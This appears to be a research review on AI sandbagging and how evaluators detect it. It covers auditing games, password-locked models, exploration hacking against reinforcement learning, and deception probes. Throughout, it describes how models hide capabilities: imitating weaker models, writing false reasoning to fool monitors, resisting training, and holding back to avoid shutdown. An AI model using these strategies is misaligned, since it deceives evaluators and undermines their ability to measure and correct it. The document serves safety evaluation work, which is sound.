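After training on one science solution, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 in tic-tac-toe, as the team had hoped. But the trusted model's gains also carried over to other tests. Training it on a programming solution raised its reasoning score by 10 points, as much as training on reasoning itself. An improvement on a different test was therefore not a clear sign of sandbagging.

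The lack of an improvement could be just as misleading, as it was with Oak. Training Oak on a reasoning example raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. A model that holds back only on hacking has nothing to unlearn on a reasoning test. The blue team took the lack of improvement as a sign that Oak was benign and dropped the one correct verdict it had reached in the first phase.

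This is a serious problem for evaluators who can demonstrate only harmless tasks and hope the effect will spread to dangerous ones. The team also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, but that didn't help either. The models soon stopped refusing, but their test scores generally fell. Earlier studies had more success with this method, though they often used training data much closer to the tests.

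After the game, the researchers tried methods that the blue team hadn't used. One was to add random noise to a model's weights, on the theory that noise disrupts sandbagging before it damages the underlying skill. This sometimes raised the model's scores. At the best noise level, the average gain was about 9% on tasks where models were sandbagging and 4% where they were not. The gap was too small and inconsistent to be a reliable sign of sandbagging.

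The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into separate features that people can try to interpret. On the tests, Cedar showed raised activity in a feature that an automated labeller had linked to acknowledging possibly incorrect information. But the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have read that as a sign of sandbagging too. The researchers couldn't agree on how much sparse autoencoders would have helped the blue team, and they already knew which models were sandbagging when they tried the technique.

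### How far the result carries

The game is good evidence that a model can hide its capabilities from a competent team, but weak evidence of how often evaluators would fail. Only one blue team played, and it examined ten models, including five in an easier trial game. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same public model. The tests had clear right answers, and the researchers expect sandbagging to be harder to detect in open-ended work.

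The blue team also worked under restrictions that would not apply to a developer. It couldn't compare Cedar with the model it came from, while a developer would have earlier versions of its own model and some idea of how it should perform. Outside evaluators are closer to the blue team's position.

The largest limitation is that the red team trained underperformance directly into the models. Cedar and Oak never had to reason about whether or how to sandbag, so the blue team had no such reasoning to find. In that respect, a model that decided to sandbag by itself might be easier to catch. The AI Security Institute makes this point in its own account of the game.

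The same limitation makes the training result less reassuring. Cedar may have had something like a reflex to answer badly, which one demonstration was enough to override. A model with its own reasons for hiding a skill might resist the training or adapt to it. The researchers caution that skills may have been easier to elicit from the models in the game than from real sandbaggers.

### Checks that look for clumsy wrong answers

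Evaluators with only black-box access need tests that work on outputs alone. Researchers have been considering such tests since at least 2024, when van der Weij and colleagues published *AI Sandbagging*. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, that paper showed that frontier models could underperform on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance. It also proposed checking how accuracy changes with question difficulty. A crude sandbagger might fail easy and hard questions equally often, but Cedar copied a real weak model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its pattern of performance.

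Clinical psychologists use a similar idea to catch people who fake memory loss or other impairments. On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows none of the answers should score at about chance. Someone who scores well below chance must know at least some of the right answers and be avoiding them. With 500 questions and ten options each, random guessing gives about 50 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 7, so ignorance is a poor explanation for a score of 25.

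*Below-Chance Blindness*, from April 2026, tested three small models in physics, law, psychology and economics. When the models were instructed to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, where chance was 10%. Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, mostly ignored the instruction.

But both models could tell which answers to avoid. When told to choose the option they thought least likely to be correct, rather than just to underperform, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3%.

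A score below chance can reveal an agent that avoids the right answers too thoroughly, as GPT-4o-mini did in Chaudhary's arithmetic test. But an agent can pass this check by guessing at random. An agent that faithfully imitates a weak model would pass without trying to, because the weak model rarely scores below chance. The check also misses most people who fake poor performance, so clinicians combine several such tests.

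The third model in the study, Llama-3-8B, did follow the instruction, but mostly by favouring certain option letters. The follow-up study on option order, also from April 2026, tested whether the answers at those letters could explain the preference. It rotated the options on 2,000 questions so that each letter had a different answer. Llama chose option E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after.

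Llama's accuracy therefore depended heavily on the position of the correct answer. With the rotated options, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% of the time when it was at A. Its overall accuracy when answering honestly was 38%, so the instruction to underperform made it much more accurate on questions whose answer was at E.

An evaluator could find this pattern by counting answer letters, without access to the model's internals. Llama's overall bias towards E is clear, but the mechanism is less clear, because on individual questions the model kept the same letter after the rotation only 37.3% of the time. The study had set 50% in advance as the threshold for concluding that the model was following position.

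The study found this bias in only one model under one explicit instruction, and it does not establish how often honest models under pressure would show something similar. It also suggests that the check may become less useful as models become more sophisticated. An agent that copied a real weak model's answers would also copy how often that model picks each letter.

### Asking the same question in different ways

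Another approach is to reword a question and check whether the answers stay consistent. *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026) calls its version Cross-Context Consistency, or C³. The idea is that a model that can't answer will be confused in a consistent way across wordings, but a capable model has to choose how to look weak each time, and its choices will vary.

C³ turns the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and averages the distances between them. According to an abstract on the website of MATS, a fellowship programme, C³ detected sandbagging in models that researchers had instructed or fine-tuned to underperform, in settings where other black-box methods failed.

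That is encouraging, but there are reasons to doubt that real ignorance is so consistent. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) study a similar measure with almost the same name for a different purpose. They put an irrelevant sentence before a question and check how much the answers change. For example, they begin a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace with a remark about tourists visiting an ancient castle.

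Across 16 models and six benchmarks, answers that changed less were more likely to be correct. The measure ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 92% of the time on simple maths problems, but only about 60% of the time on high-school statistics, compared with 50% by chance.

These models weren't sandbagging, so ordinary wrong answers also vary with context. Inconsistency alone therefore can't identify a sandbagger, and C³ works only if faked mistakes vary more than honest ones, or in a different way. A model that invents a new mistake for each wording could well show such a difference. But if a model accurately imitated a particular weak model on every wording, it would reproduce the weak model's inconsistencies too, and the difference would disappear.

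*Playing Dumb* proposes asking questions about biosecurity both as a formal test and in casual conversation. This could catch a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test, but it would miss one that holds back on dangerous biology wherever the subject comes up. It would probably also have missed Cedar, which underperformed unless given a password.

Detectors can also appear to work for the wrong reasons. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, from the group behind C³ (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues), describes a lie detector trained on embeddings of honest and deceptive text. It caught 89% of deceptive answers when the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so it would have been almost useless to an evaluator investigating a single suspect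 model.

### Predicting how a rational agent would sandbag

In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) first work out what a rational agent would do in a test. They use a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards, and add the requirement that the agent survive an evaluation.

In each of the evaluation's 50 rounds, the agent chooses one of five actions, which range from a very dangerous one worth 78.4 points on average to an almost harmless one worth 2.4. No round is worth more than 90 points. The agent wants points, but they also count as evidence of danger. If its total reaches a set limit, the evaluators shut it down and it loses everything it has gained. If it stays under the limit, it can then act freely for a further period.

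The agent's best policy here is to sandbag. With a limit of 200 points, it soon switches mostly to the harmless action, although it knows that the dangerous one gives a higher reward. To detect this, Dyer and colleagues calculate the likelihood ratio between this policy and that of an incapable agent that always takes the harmless action.

In simulations, the test worked almost perfectly with a limit of 500 points, even when the agent expected 10^200 rounds of freedom afterwards. With a limit of 100 points, it was almost useless once the agent expected 100 rounds of freedom.

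The model's rules suggest why. Suppose an agent cares overwhelmingly about being released and has taken the harmless action until four rounds remain, leaving it with about 110 points. Four scores of 90 would bring it to 470, still below the limit of 500, so it can safely take the most dangerous action in all four rounds. An incapable agent would almost never produce such a run of high scores. With a limit of 100, the agent can safely take the most dangerous action only in the last round, and only if it scored zero in all 49 earlier rounds. Even if it always takes the harmless action in those rounds, the chance of that is only about 8%.

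The test therefore catches agents that try to gain what they can during the evaluation. An agent with nothing to gain from high scores during the test could take the harmless action throughout, and its scores would then be identical to those of the incapable agent. Dyer and colleagues accept that an advanced agent might foresee their test and sandbag in a more sophisticated way.

They suggest making agents believe that the limit is lenient, or that any freedom after the test will be short. Making the limit seem lenient conflicts with Barnett and Thiergart's advice to set conservative red lines, because in this model an agent that knows the limit is low has to imitate incompetence more fully. A developer could avoid the conflict by keeping the limit secret, but outsiders could not then easily hold the developer to it.

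### Imitation without training

Researchers disagree most about whether a model could imitate a weaker one as well as Cedar did without being trained to. The trial game gives some reason to doubt it. One sandbagger, Tarun, had learned to underperform from examples the red team produced by telling a model to do badly. Tarun sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the blue team caught it by reading its transcripts. The researchers think today's models probably couldn't reliably sandbag without being detected unless trained to, but say they can't offer strong assurances.

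Evidence about stronger models is less comforting. According to the study of option order, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models could write false reasoning to hide their sandbagging from monitors that read it, and that this worked 16 to 36% of the time. GPT-6 Astra has since evaded OpenAI's monitor far more often. But fooling a monitor one question at a time is easier than matching the overall pattern of a weaker model's mistakes, and OpenAI's results don't show whether Astra could match that pattern.

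To test this properly, researchers need models that decide to sandbag and work out how on their own. The auditing-game researchers suggested creating them by fine-tuning on invented documents, as *Propensities Please* later did with Kimi K2.6. But that experiment counted only errors that looked deliberate in the transcript, so it didn't measure how well Kimi could hide its sandbagging.

Long agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, are even harder to judge. Their length makes it more difficult for a strong model to imitate a weak one faithfully. But weak models often fail early, so the imitator may need to make only one believable mistake and can then keep failing. Evaluators could correct the mistake and let the model continue, so that an imitator would have to find another way to fail.

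The auditing game offers only a little evidence on this question, from the hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. The red team expected such tasks to be difficult for deception probes, because a model can fail them without saying anything false. In tic-tac-toe, Cedar was supposed to copy the trusted model, which won or drew 97% of its games, but Cedar did much worse. This didn't reveal that Cedar was sandbagging, because larger honest models can also do worse than the trusted model at this game. In the first phase, the blue team estimated only a 20% chance that Cedar was sandbagging at tic-tac-toe.

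## Whether training recovers what a model hides

An evaluator who can't tell a sandbagger from a weak model can train every model on the task and use the score after training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on one correct demonstration recovered what both sandbagging models had hidden. Other experiments have tried this approach with different tasks, other kinds of hidden skill, and models that researchers trained to resist it. The results depend heavily on whether the evaluator has good demonstrations.

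### How many demonstrations it takes

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) introduced password-locked models to test whether training recovers hidden capabilities. These are models fine-tuned to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password, and a much weaker one otherwise. For example, a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs about as badly as Pythia-1B, a model a seventh of its size, unless the prompt contained the password.

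Three of the tasks required long answers: writing programs, solving maths problems, and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code. A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on these tasks, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. Recovering it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

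With good demonstrations, the models recovered nearly all their hidden performance on every task except code critiques, where a large gap remained. The model had learned its hidden skill through reinforcement learning, and it probably couldn't imitate the reference critiques well. It recovered almost fully when the researchers trained it on critiques from the strong model whose skill it was hiding. A real evaluator wouldn't have those critiques.

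The critiques show that a model can stay below its teachers after training and still be hiding better performance. The researchers graded critiques by how closely they matched the reference critiques, so the references were correct by definition. The trained model scored well below them, yet with the password it could do much better than it did after training.

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the models on demonstrations from a weaker teacher, Llama 7B. The trained models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they could with the password. The researchers say this weakens the conclusions of tests such as those on Claude 3, in which Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

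Demonstrations of one kind of problem often helped with others. The researchers divided the maths problems by topic and by difficulty, and MMLU by subject, then trained on 512 demonstrations from a single part. In maths, this raised performance on the other parts as much as training on the full range did. The same was usually true in MMLU, but the result varied by subject. In a model locked on both programming and maths, training on one also improved the other. When each part had its own password, training on one part also helped with the others, although those locks were weaker from the start.

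These results look much better than those of the auditing game, where training Oak on a reasoning test did not raise its hacking score. But the models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained were also underperforming on the training problems, so the training had something to correct.

### When prompting does better than training

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared a wider range of methods. According to Jang and colleagues, the paper tested password-locked models using solved examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning, and found that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

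They also built models with a second kind of lock, circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity that a skill depends on. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later ran their own comparison on both kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. The table gives accuracy after each method for locked versions of a base Mistral model and of one also trained to follow instructions.

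| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-following | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the opening of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
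| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

No method was reliably best. Five examples worked well on both password-locked models, but on the circuit-broken base model they recovered less than half as much as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked on that model but did badly on the password-locked ones, which seems to contradict both earlier studies. One possible reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations. Fine-tuning was also erratic. Five runs of training all the weights of the password-locked base model gave scores with a standard deviation of 17 points.

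The second column is the most worrying for an evaluator looking for an upper bound. Training all of that model's weights on correct demonstrations left its score at 17.8%, while writing the first words of its answer brought it to 50.3%. An evaluator who relied on the trained score would have underestimated the model by at least 32 points.

Results were equally mixed for ordinary models told to underperform. Mistral-24B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 24% to 16% with five solved examples but rose to 68% with fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose to 73% with the examples but averaged only 64% with fine-tuning. An evaluator should therefore try several methods, repeat the training runs, and use the highest score overall.

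### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

For tasks without demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues tested several versions of reinforcement learning. In one, the locked model made 640 attempts, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code critiques, provided the locked model was imitating a weak model that sometimes succeeded. It worked less well in maths when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that there were few good attempts to reinforce. When a model had learned to produce random tokens instead of poor answers, there was almost nothing to reinforce. Fine-tuning first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often helped, because the model then started from better attempts.

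Those models only copied a weaker system's answers. Jang and colleagues tested models that used a deliberate strategy to underperform, which is closer to exploration hacking. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B to hold back on biosecurity questions or on programming tasks relevant to AI research, then tried to recover the skill with reinforcement learning.

On KernelBench, which tests how well models write efficient code for AI chips, a model that had only been told to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 training steps. A version that had been trained to underperform stayed well below normal for more than 500 steps. In two other experiments, the models held back only when a prompt looked like part of a safety evaluation, so the researchers could compare performance with and without that cue. They later fine-tuned these models on examples of good behaviour.

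| Model | Result of reinforcement learning | Result of fine-tuning on good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, lightly trained to resist | Performance rose to two to three times its starting level | Full recovery after about 80 steps |
| Programming, heavily trained to resist | Little improvement | Full recovery after about 100 steps |
| Biosecurity questions with a search tool | Accuracy fell when the evaluation cue was present and rose when it wasn't | Accuracy with the cue rose from 80% to 98% after 10 steps |

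In the programming experiment, the heavily trained model passed about 65% of the test cases without the cue and 20% with it. Throughout reinforcement learning, it continued to perform well on prompts without the cue, while its scores on cued prompts stayed flat. An evaluator who saw only the cued scores could have mistaken them for the limit of its ability.

Models were less able to resist training on tasks that awarded partial credit. Different attempts at a program pass different test cases, so some score better than others even when the model is holding back, and training can reinforce those. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, so training has no partly successful attempts to reinforce. Evaluators can therefore make reinforcement learning a more reliable way to recover hidden capabilities by choosing tasks with finer scoring, though this won't help if success depends on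 a single piece of information that the model can leave out of every attempt.

The experiments show that a model can resist training, but not that it would succeed against a developer's best effort. They used one reinforcement learning algorithm, one implementation of it, and one family of fairly small models. The researchers acknowledge that other algorithms, different rewards or longer training might have recovered more.

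### What good examples require

Fine-tuning recovered performance even in the models that resisted reinforcement learning. In the biosecurity experiment, the researchers used 2,560 examples of a model searching properly and answering well. Half included the evaluation cue, so the model practised answering well in the situation where it had learned to hold back. Within 60 steps, it also regained its original performance on a separate virology test.

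For the programming tasks, the researchers took examples from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, and kept only the high-quality ones. An evaluator could do the same with any weaker model that sometimes succeeds, but not for a task that no trusted person or model can do.

In a post about the work, Jang, Falck and colleagues call the reliance on good examples optimistic. Developers worry most about long, advanced tasks, and they would use reinforcement learning for those because they had no good examples. The paper describes the fine-tuning experiments as a basic check and leaves weaker teachers and easier tasks to later research.

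### What monitoring and noise detected

To test whether an evaluator could notice the resistance, Jang and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5-mini, to rate how suspicious each answer looked. Even without access to the private reasoning, its ratings reliably separated the resisting models from smaller Qwen models that really were less capable. The ratings were slightly less accurate when GPT-5-mini had less guidance on what to look for.

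This result is better than the blue team's in the auditing game, but the task was easier because the less capable models were ordinary small models that nobody had altered to look suspicious.

Adding random noise to the weights gave another signal of sandbagging. As the noise increased, performance on ordinary prompts fell steadily, while performance on prompts with the evaluation cue rose before collapsing. But the researchers added noise only to the LoRA weights, the small set they had added during fine-tuning. A model that had started sandbagging during its original training would have no such separate set. Niyigaba and colleagues added noise to all the weights and recovered little capability from the password-locked models and none from the circuit-broken ones.

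### What frontier models say about their own training

To test whether models would think of resisting on their own, Jang and colleagues told a range of frontier models that they were in reinforcement learning and that showing dangerous skills would lead to shutdown or retraining. No training took place. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read their reasoning and classified the answers.

When the models were told little more than that they were in training, they mostly answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers to avoid revealing harmful information. Few reasoned about how training on their answers would change them. When the prompt also encouraged strategic thinking and gave them a way to underperform, accuracy fell by about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These drops partly reflect obedience, because the prompt had told the models what to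 do.

In a second experiment, 12 models had to discover their situation by reading files. The classifier found exploration hacking in 23.3% of attempts when the files included a strategy and 17.9% when they gave the least information. Each condition had only 240 attempts, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Many models reasoned about the training and then answered normally.

Jang and colleagues conclude that frontier models can reason about exploration hacking but are not inclined to do it spontaneously. The 17.9% rate when models had the least information makes that conclusion less reassuring than it sounds, though even then the files gave them a reason to hold back. Resisting real training would also take much more than an occasional bad answer. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the classifier could identify a model's motive only when the model wrote it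 down.

### Reasoning that nobody can demonstrate

Fine-tuning is harder with reasoning models because people can't easily write examples of their long private reasoning. For now, a trusted model can often produce readable reasoning to train on, but that may not work if future models reason in a private shorthand, or in numbers instead of words.

In 2026, researchers tested three ways around this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They told it to fail Olympiad maths problems and to try its best at everything else. The training answers came from a weaker model, GPT-4.1 nano.

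The simplest method was to leave the reasoning blank and train the model only on the answers. This recovered a substantial part of its maths performance, but apparently because the training made the model worse at following its system prompt in general, including the instruction to sandbag. Training the model to talk like a pirate also recovered performance. These methods may not work on a model that sandbags for its own reasons, since its sandbagging wouldn't depend on a system prompt.

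Leaving the reasoning blank in training also means that a strategic agent could tell training from the test. It could answer well when it had no room to reason and sandbag when it did. The researchers tried to build a model that would do this, but ordinary training removed the behaviour. They don't regard that as proof that it can't happen.

The second method let the model write its own reasoning, then trained it on the other model's answer. This made it worse at maths, because the reasoning and the answer often disagreed. In one case, the model planned to solve a programming problem by listing prime numbers in advance, but the answer it was trained on used a different approach. Removing such mismatches prevented most of the damage. An evaluator couldn't find these mismatches if the reasoning were in a form people can't read.

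The third method used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that made a good answer more likely. It recovered nearly full performance when the good answers came from a version of gpt-oss-20b that wasn't sandbagging, but an evaluator who had such a version wouldn't need to recover anything. The method failed when the answers came from GPT-4.1 nano.

### Whether real sandbaggers would be easier or harder to unlock

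All this evidence comes from models that researchers made to underperform, which may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags on its own. A password-locked model needs only the simple rule of answering badly unless the password is present. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that whether a real model hides its skills might depend on the context in much more complicated ways. They also trained their models to be good at each task before locking them, which probably made the good answers easier to recover.

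A further experiment used very small models that were locked from the start of training, rather than afterwards, to test how much the method of locking matters. These models took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the total was still small. The result suggests that underperformance that develops early in training could be harder to remove, but the models had only 18 million parameters and only applied simple functions to short lists of digits.

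Some locks are so weak that almost any training removes them. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's answers slightly improved performance on two of their four main tasks, even though those answers contained nothing worth learning. Other researchers found in 2026 that pirate training stopped many model organisms from misbehaving. A sophisticated method that unlocks such a model may therefore have succeeded mainly because the lock was weak.

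When those researchers trained Qwen3-32B to fail Olympiad problems, including a password made it easier for later training to restore the model's full performance. Their best guess is that practising good answers with the password keeps those answers available. Researchers also use the password to check that the model still has the skill, so including it seems to make the model easier to measure but less realistic as a test.

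A real sandbagger might instead be easier to unlock than these models. Researchers trained underperformance directly into them, sometimes for a long time, while a real sandbagger might have to work out its plan again on each problem. On KernelBench, the model that was only following an instruction lost its resistance quickly, but the one with resistance trained into its weights did not. A model whose sandbagging depends on a passing line of reasoning could be as easy to unlock as the instructed model, while one with lasting aims that training had rewarded many times might be more like the model trained to resist.

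So far there is no real case to compare model organisms with. Even if training recovered the hidden capability in ten out of ten model organisms, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure also assumes that the ten are a random sample of the ways a model might sandbag, but they are the ways that researchers have thought of and managed to build.

Even a successful recovery can miss some of what a model is able to do. Researchers call a recovery complete when the model's score after training matches its score with the password, so the test can detect only hidden performance that somebody has already seen. If the model had a better skill that neither the password nor the training brought out, researchers would still call the recovery complete. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore claim only to test whether training reveals what some reasonable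 prompt would reveal, not what a model could do with better tools or further training.

### When training teaches the skill

Training can also give a model new abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues could largely ignore this possibility, because they knew the model already had the skill and because one demonstration can hardly teach a model to program. An evaluator who trains an ordinary model on thousands of demonstrations can't tell whether the training revealed an ability or taught it.

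This often doesn't matter for an upper bound. Suppose the danger threshold is 50%, and a model scores 20% before training and 40% after. The table lists three possible explanations.

| Capability before training | What the training did | Is 40% an upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Brought out the last 5 points and taught the model another 15 | Yes, but 15 points too high |
| 40% | Stopped the model from sandbagging | Yes, exactly |
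| 70% | Taught the model to score 20 points higher while it kept hiding the rest | No |

In the first case, the bound is merely conservative, and the evaluator still correctly concludes that the model is below the threshold.

In the third case, the model is well above the threshold, but the evaluator sees the same two scores and might take the improvement as evidence that the training worked. Teaching the model makes the bound conservative only if the training has also brought out everything the model could already do, and the evaluator can't tell from a higher score whether it has.

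Training can also make a model less capable, as it did when gpt-oss-20b learned answers that contradicted its reasoning. The trained score may then be lower than the original capability, even if the model has stopped sandbagging. Evaluators can partly check for this by retesting the model on similar tasks that it had no apparent reason to fail. If its scores on those have fallen, they shouldn't use the trained score as an upper bound.

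## Whether a model's internals can supply the bound

The imitation argument applies only to an evaluator who sees only outputs. A strong agent *S* and a weak model *W* may answer every question identically, but they can't be identical inside. The weights of *S* must contain the skill that *W* lacks, because *S* could still use it after the test. They must also contain something that suppresses the skill during the test. An evaluator who reads the activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, may therefore find a difference that the transcripts don't show.

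Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, found such a difference for lies. They asked two models whether they had a particular secret goal, and both denied it. One had learned that goal in training and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, so nobody could have identified the lies from the denials alone. A classifier using the models' activations caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

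### Withholding and absence

This result is evidence that a model's internals can reveal when it is withholding an ability, but to set an upper bound, we would need to be able to tell from the internals that an ability is absent.

If an evaluator finds that a model is withholding, the low score understates the model's capability, but the evaluator still doesn't know by how much. Finding no withholding lowers *q*, the chance that a capable model would fail the test on purpose. If *q* is low and the model fails the test, it probably lacks the capability. This supports an upper bound indirectly, and it depends on how often the check would miss a model that is withholding.

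Showing directly that a capability is absent is much harder, because activations record one computation, not everything the weights could compute. A model that recalls the right answer to a multiple-choice question and picks another may leave traces of the right answer in its activations. But a model that decides at the start of a long hacking task to act like a novice never has to work out the attack, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The skill is still in the weights, but nobody has a method for listing everything a large network could do on inputs it hasn't received.

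An evaluator could train a classifier to read right answers from the activations while the model gives wrong ones. If this works, the model has the knowledge, but failure is ambiguous because the knowledge may be missing or the classifier may be unable to read the form in which the model stores it. So this method also gives only a lower bound. Niyigaba and colleagues note that research has focused much more on how sandbagging models behave and how to recover their skills than on how sandbagging changes their internal representations.

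### How a probe works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A linear probe takes the list *h* at one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The score is σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *w* is the list of weights and σ is the function that does the conversion. Researchers leave the model unchanged and choose *w* and *b* so that examples of deception score high and honest examples score low.

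Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) published an influential version in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. According to *Did you lie?*, they paired statements of fact with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained a probe to tell the two conditions apart. They scored each new answer by averaging the probe's output over the answer's tokens. They chose a threshold intended to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, and reported that the probe then caught at least 96% of deceptive answers.

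A replication in *Did you lie?* found that the released code had set the threshold using individual tokens pooled across conversations instead of one average per conversation. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. A probe can be good at ranking deceptive answers above honest ones and still perform poorly in practice, because the evaluator has to choose a threshold without knowing how a real sandbagger would score.

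### Probes on models told to underperform

In 2025, Bloom, Cooney and their colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested this kind of probe on sandbagging. They first told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer as a very weak model would. The probe was trained only on examples of the model playing an honest or dishonest person, yet it detected the sandbagging consistently well. A second model that read the Llama model's reasoning did worse as the questions got harder.

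They then used hacking challenges and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose accuracy fell from 46% to 26% when they told it to hide its abilities. The probes ranked a sandbagging transcript above an honest one 97 to 99% of the time, compared with 74% for the model that read the transcripts. With a threshold set on ordinary chats, the better probe caught 15 of the 17 transcripts that counted as sandbagging (88%) and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. With so few sandbagging transcripts, that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 64%.

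It is also unclear what the probe was detecting. One reader objected that a model's activations carry information about its instructions, so the probe might have picked up the instruction to sandbag instead of any thinking about sandbagging. The team thought it detected something like lying or wrongness, but conceded that their evidence was not strong. If the probe detects wrongness, it could also flag an honest model that fails to solve a challenge and submits a guess.

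The team trained four models to sandbag in response to cues instead of the instruction. The probes did worse on these models, to varying degrees.

### Probes on models that never state their intent

A probe is most useful when a model's text gives no clue that it is sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Boxo and colleagues in which a sandbagging probe's ranking accuracy dropped from 94% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, on models that never stated their intent in text.

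*Did you lie?* found a similar drop in 13 models trained to hide something, including some that do badly at maths in English but normally in other languages. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. The median for Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe was 0.85 on models told to lie, but 0.52 on the trained models. A newer probe's score, based on the activations when a model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The paper concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other tools.

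Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with more data and larger probes. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which the context usually determines whether a statement is true, so that the same labels work for any model. Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that takes input from several layers and many tokens at once. After the model answers, the evaluator adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fills in the model's reply once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compares the probe's scores for the two versions.

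One of their experiments resembles a capability test. They found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint pointing to a different answer. When the model switched, the probe could usually tell that the model didn't believe its new answer, and it was almost perfect on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. But a simpler method did about as well on those models. It compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that the hint had changed its answer, which requires much less access than reading activations.

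The probe ranked lies above honest denials 90.4 to 99.7% of the time for five of the eight models trained to hide a goal. The worst result, 63%, was for the model that sandbagged on maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working properly and that this model didn't necessarily believe it was sandbagging when they asked. The figure rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Even if they are right, the probe would not alert an evaluator to the model's underperformance.

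Another model secretly promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when a business customer asked about this goal, but only 2% when a free user did. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may "believe" it has no such goal, and warn that testing a model while its scheming persona is inactive may reveal nothing.

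### Sandbagging or fine-tuning

Researchers usually make a sandbagging model by fine-tuning an ordinary one. A probe can then tell the two apart by recognising any trace of the fine-tuning. Such a probe would score well in the experiment but miss a model that had learned to sandbag during its original training. In November 2026, Soopal and colleagues reported that probes which seemed to detect sandbagging were largely detecting fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning.

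This objection applies less to Hollinsworth and colleagues, because many of their comparisons involve a single set of weights. They compared a model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have, so both groups of answers came from the same fine-tuned model. They also used Chinese-developed models that sometimes answer politically sensitive questions falsely and sometimes truthfully. They hadn't fine-tuned these models, yet all their probes ranked false answers above truthful ones at least 98% of the time, except on the smallest model. These are good controls, but they concern false statements, and a model can fail a hacking challenge on purpose without stating anything false.

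Model organisms can also make probes look worse than they are. Researchers may have trained a model to answer badly by reflex. Such a model doesn't believe it is deceiving anyone, so there is no such belief for a probe to detect. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

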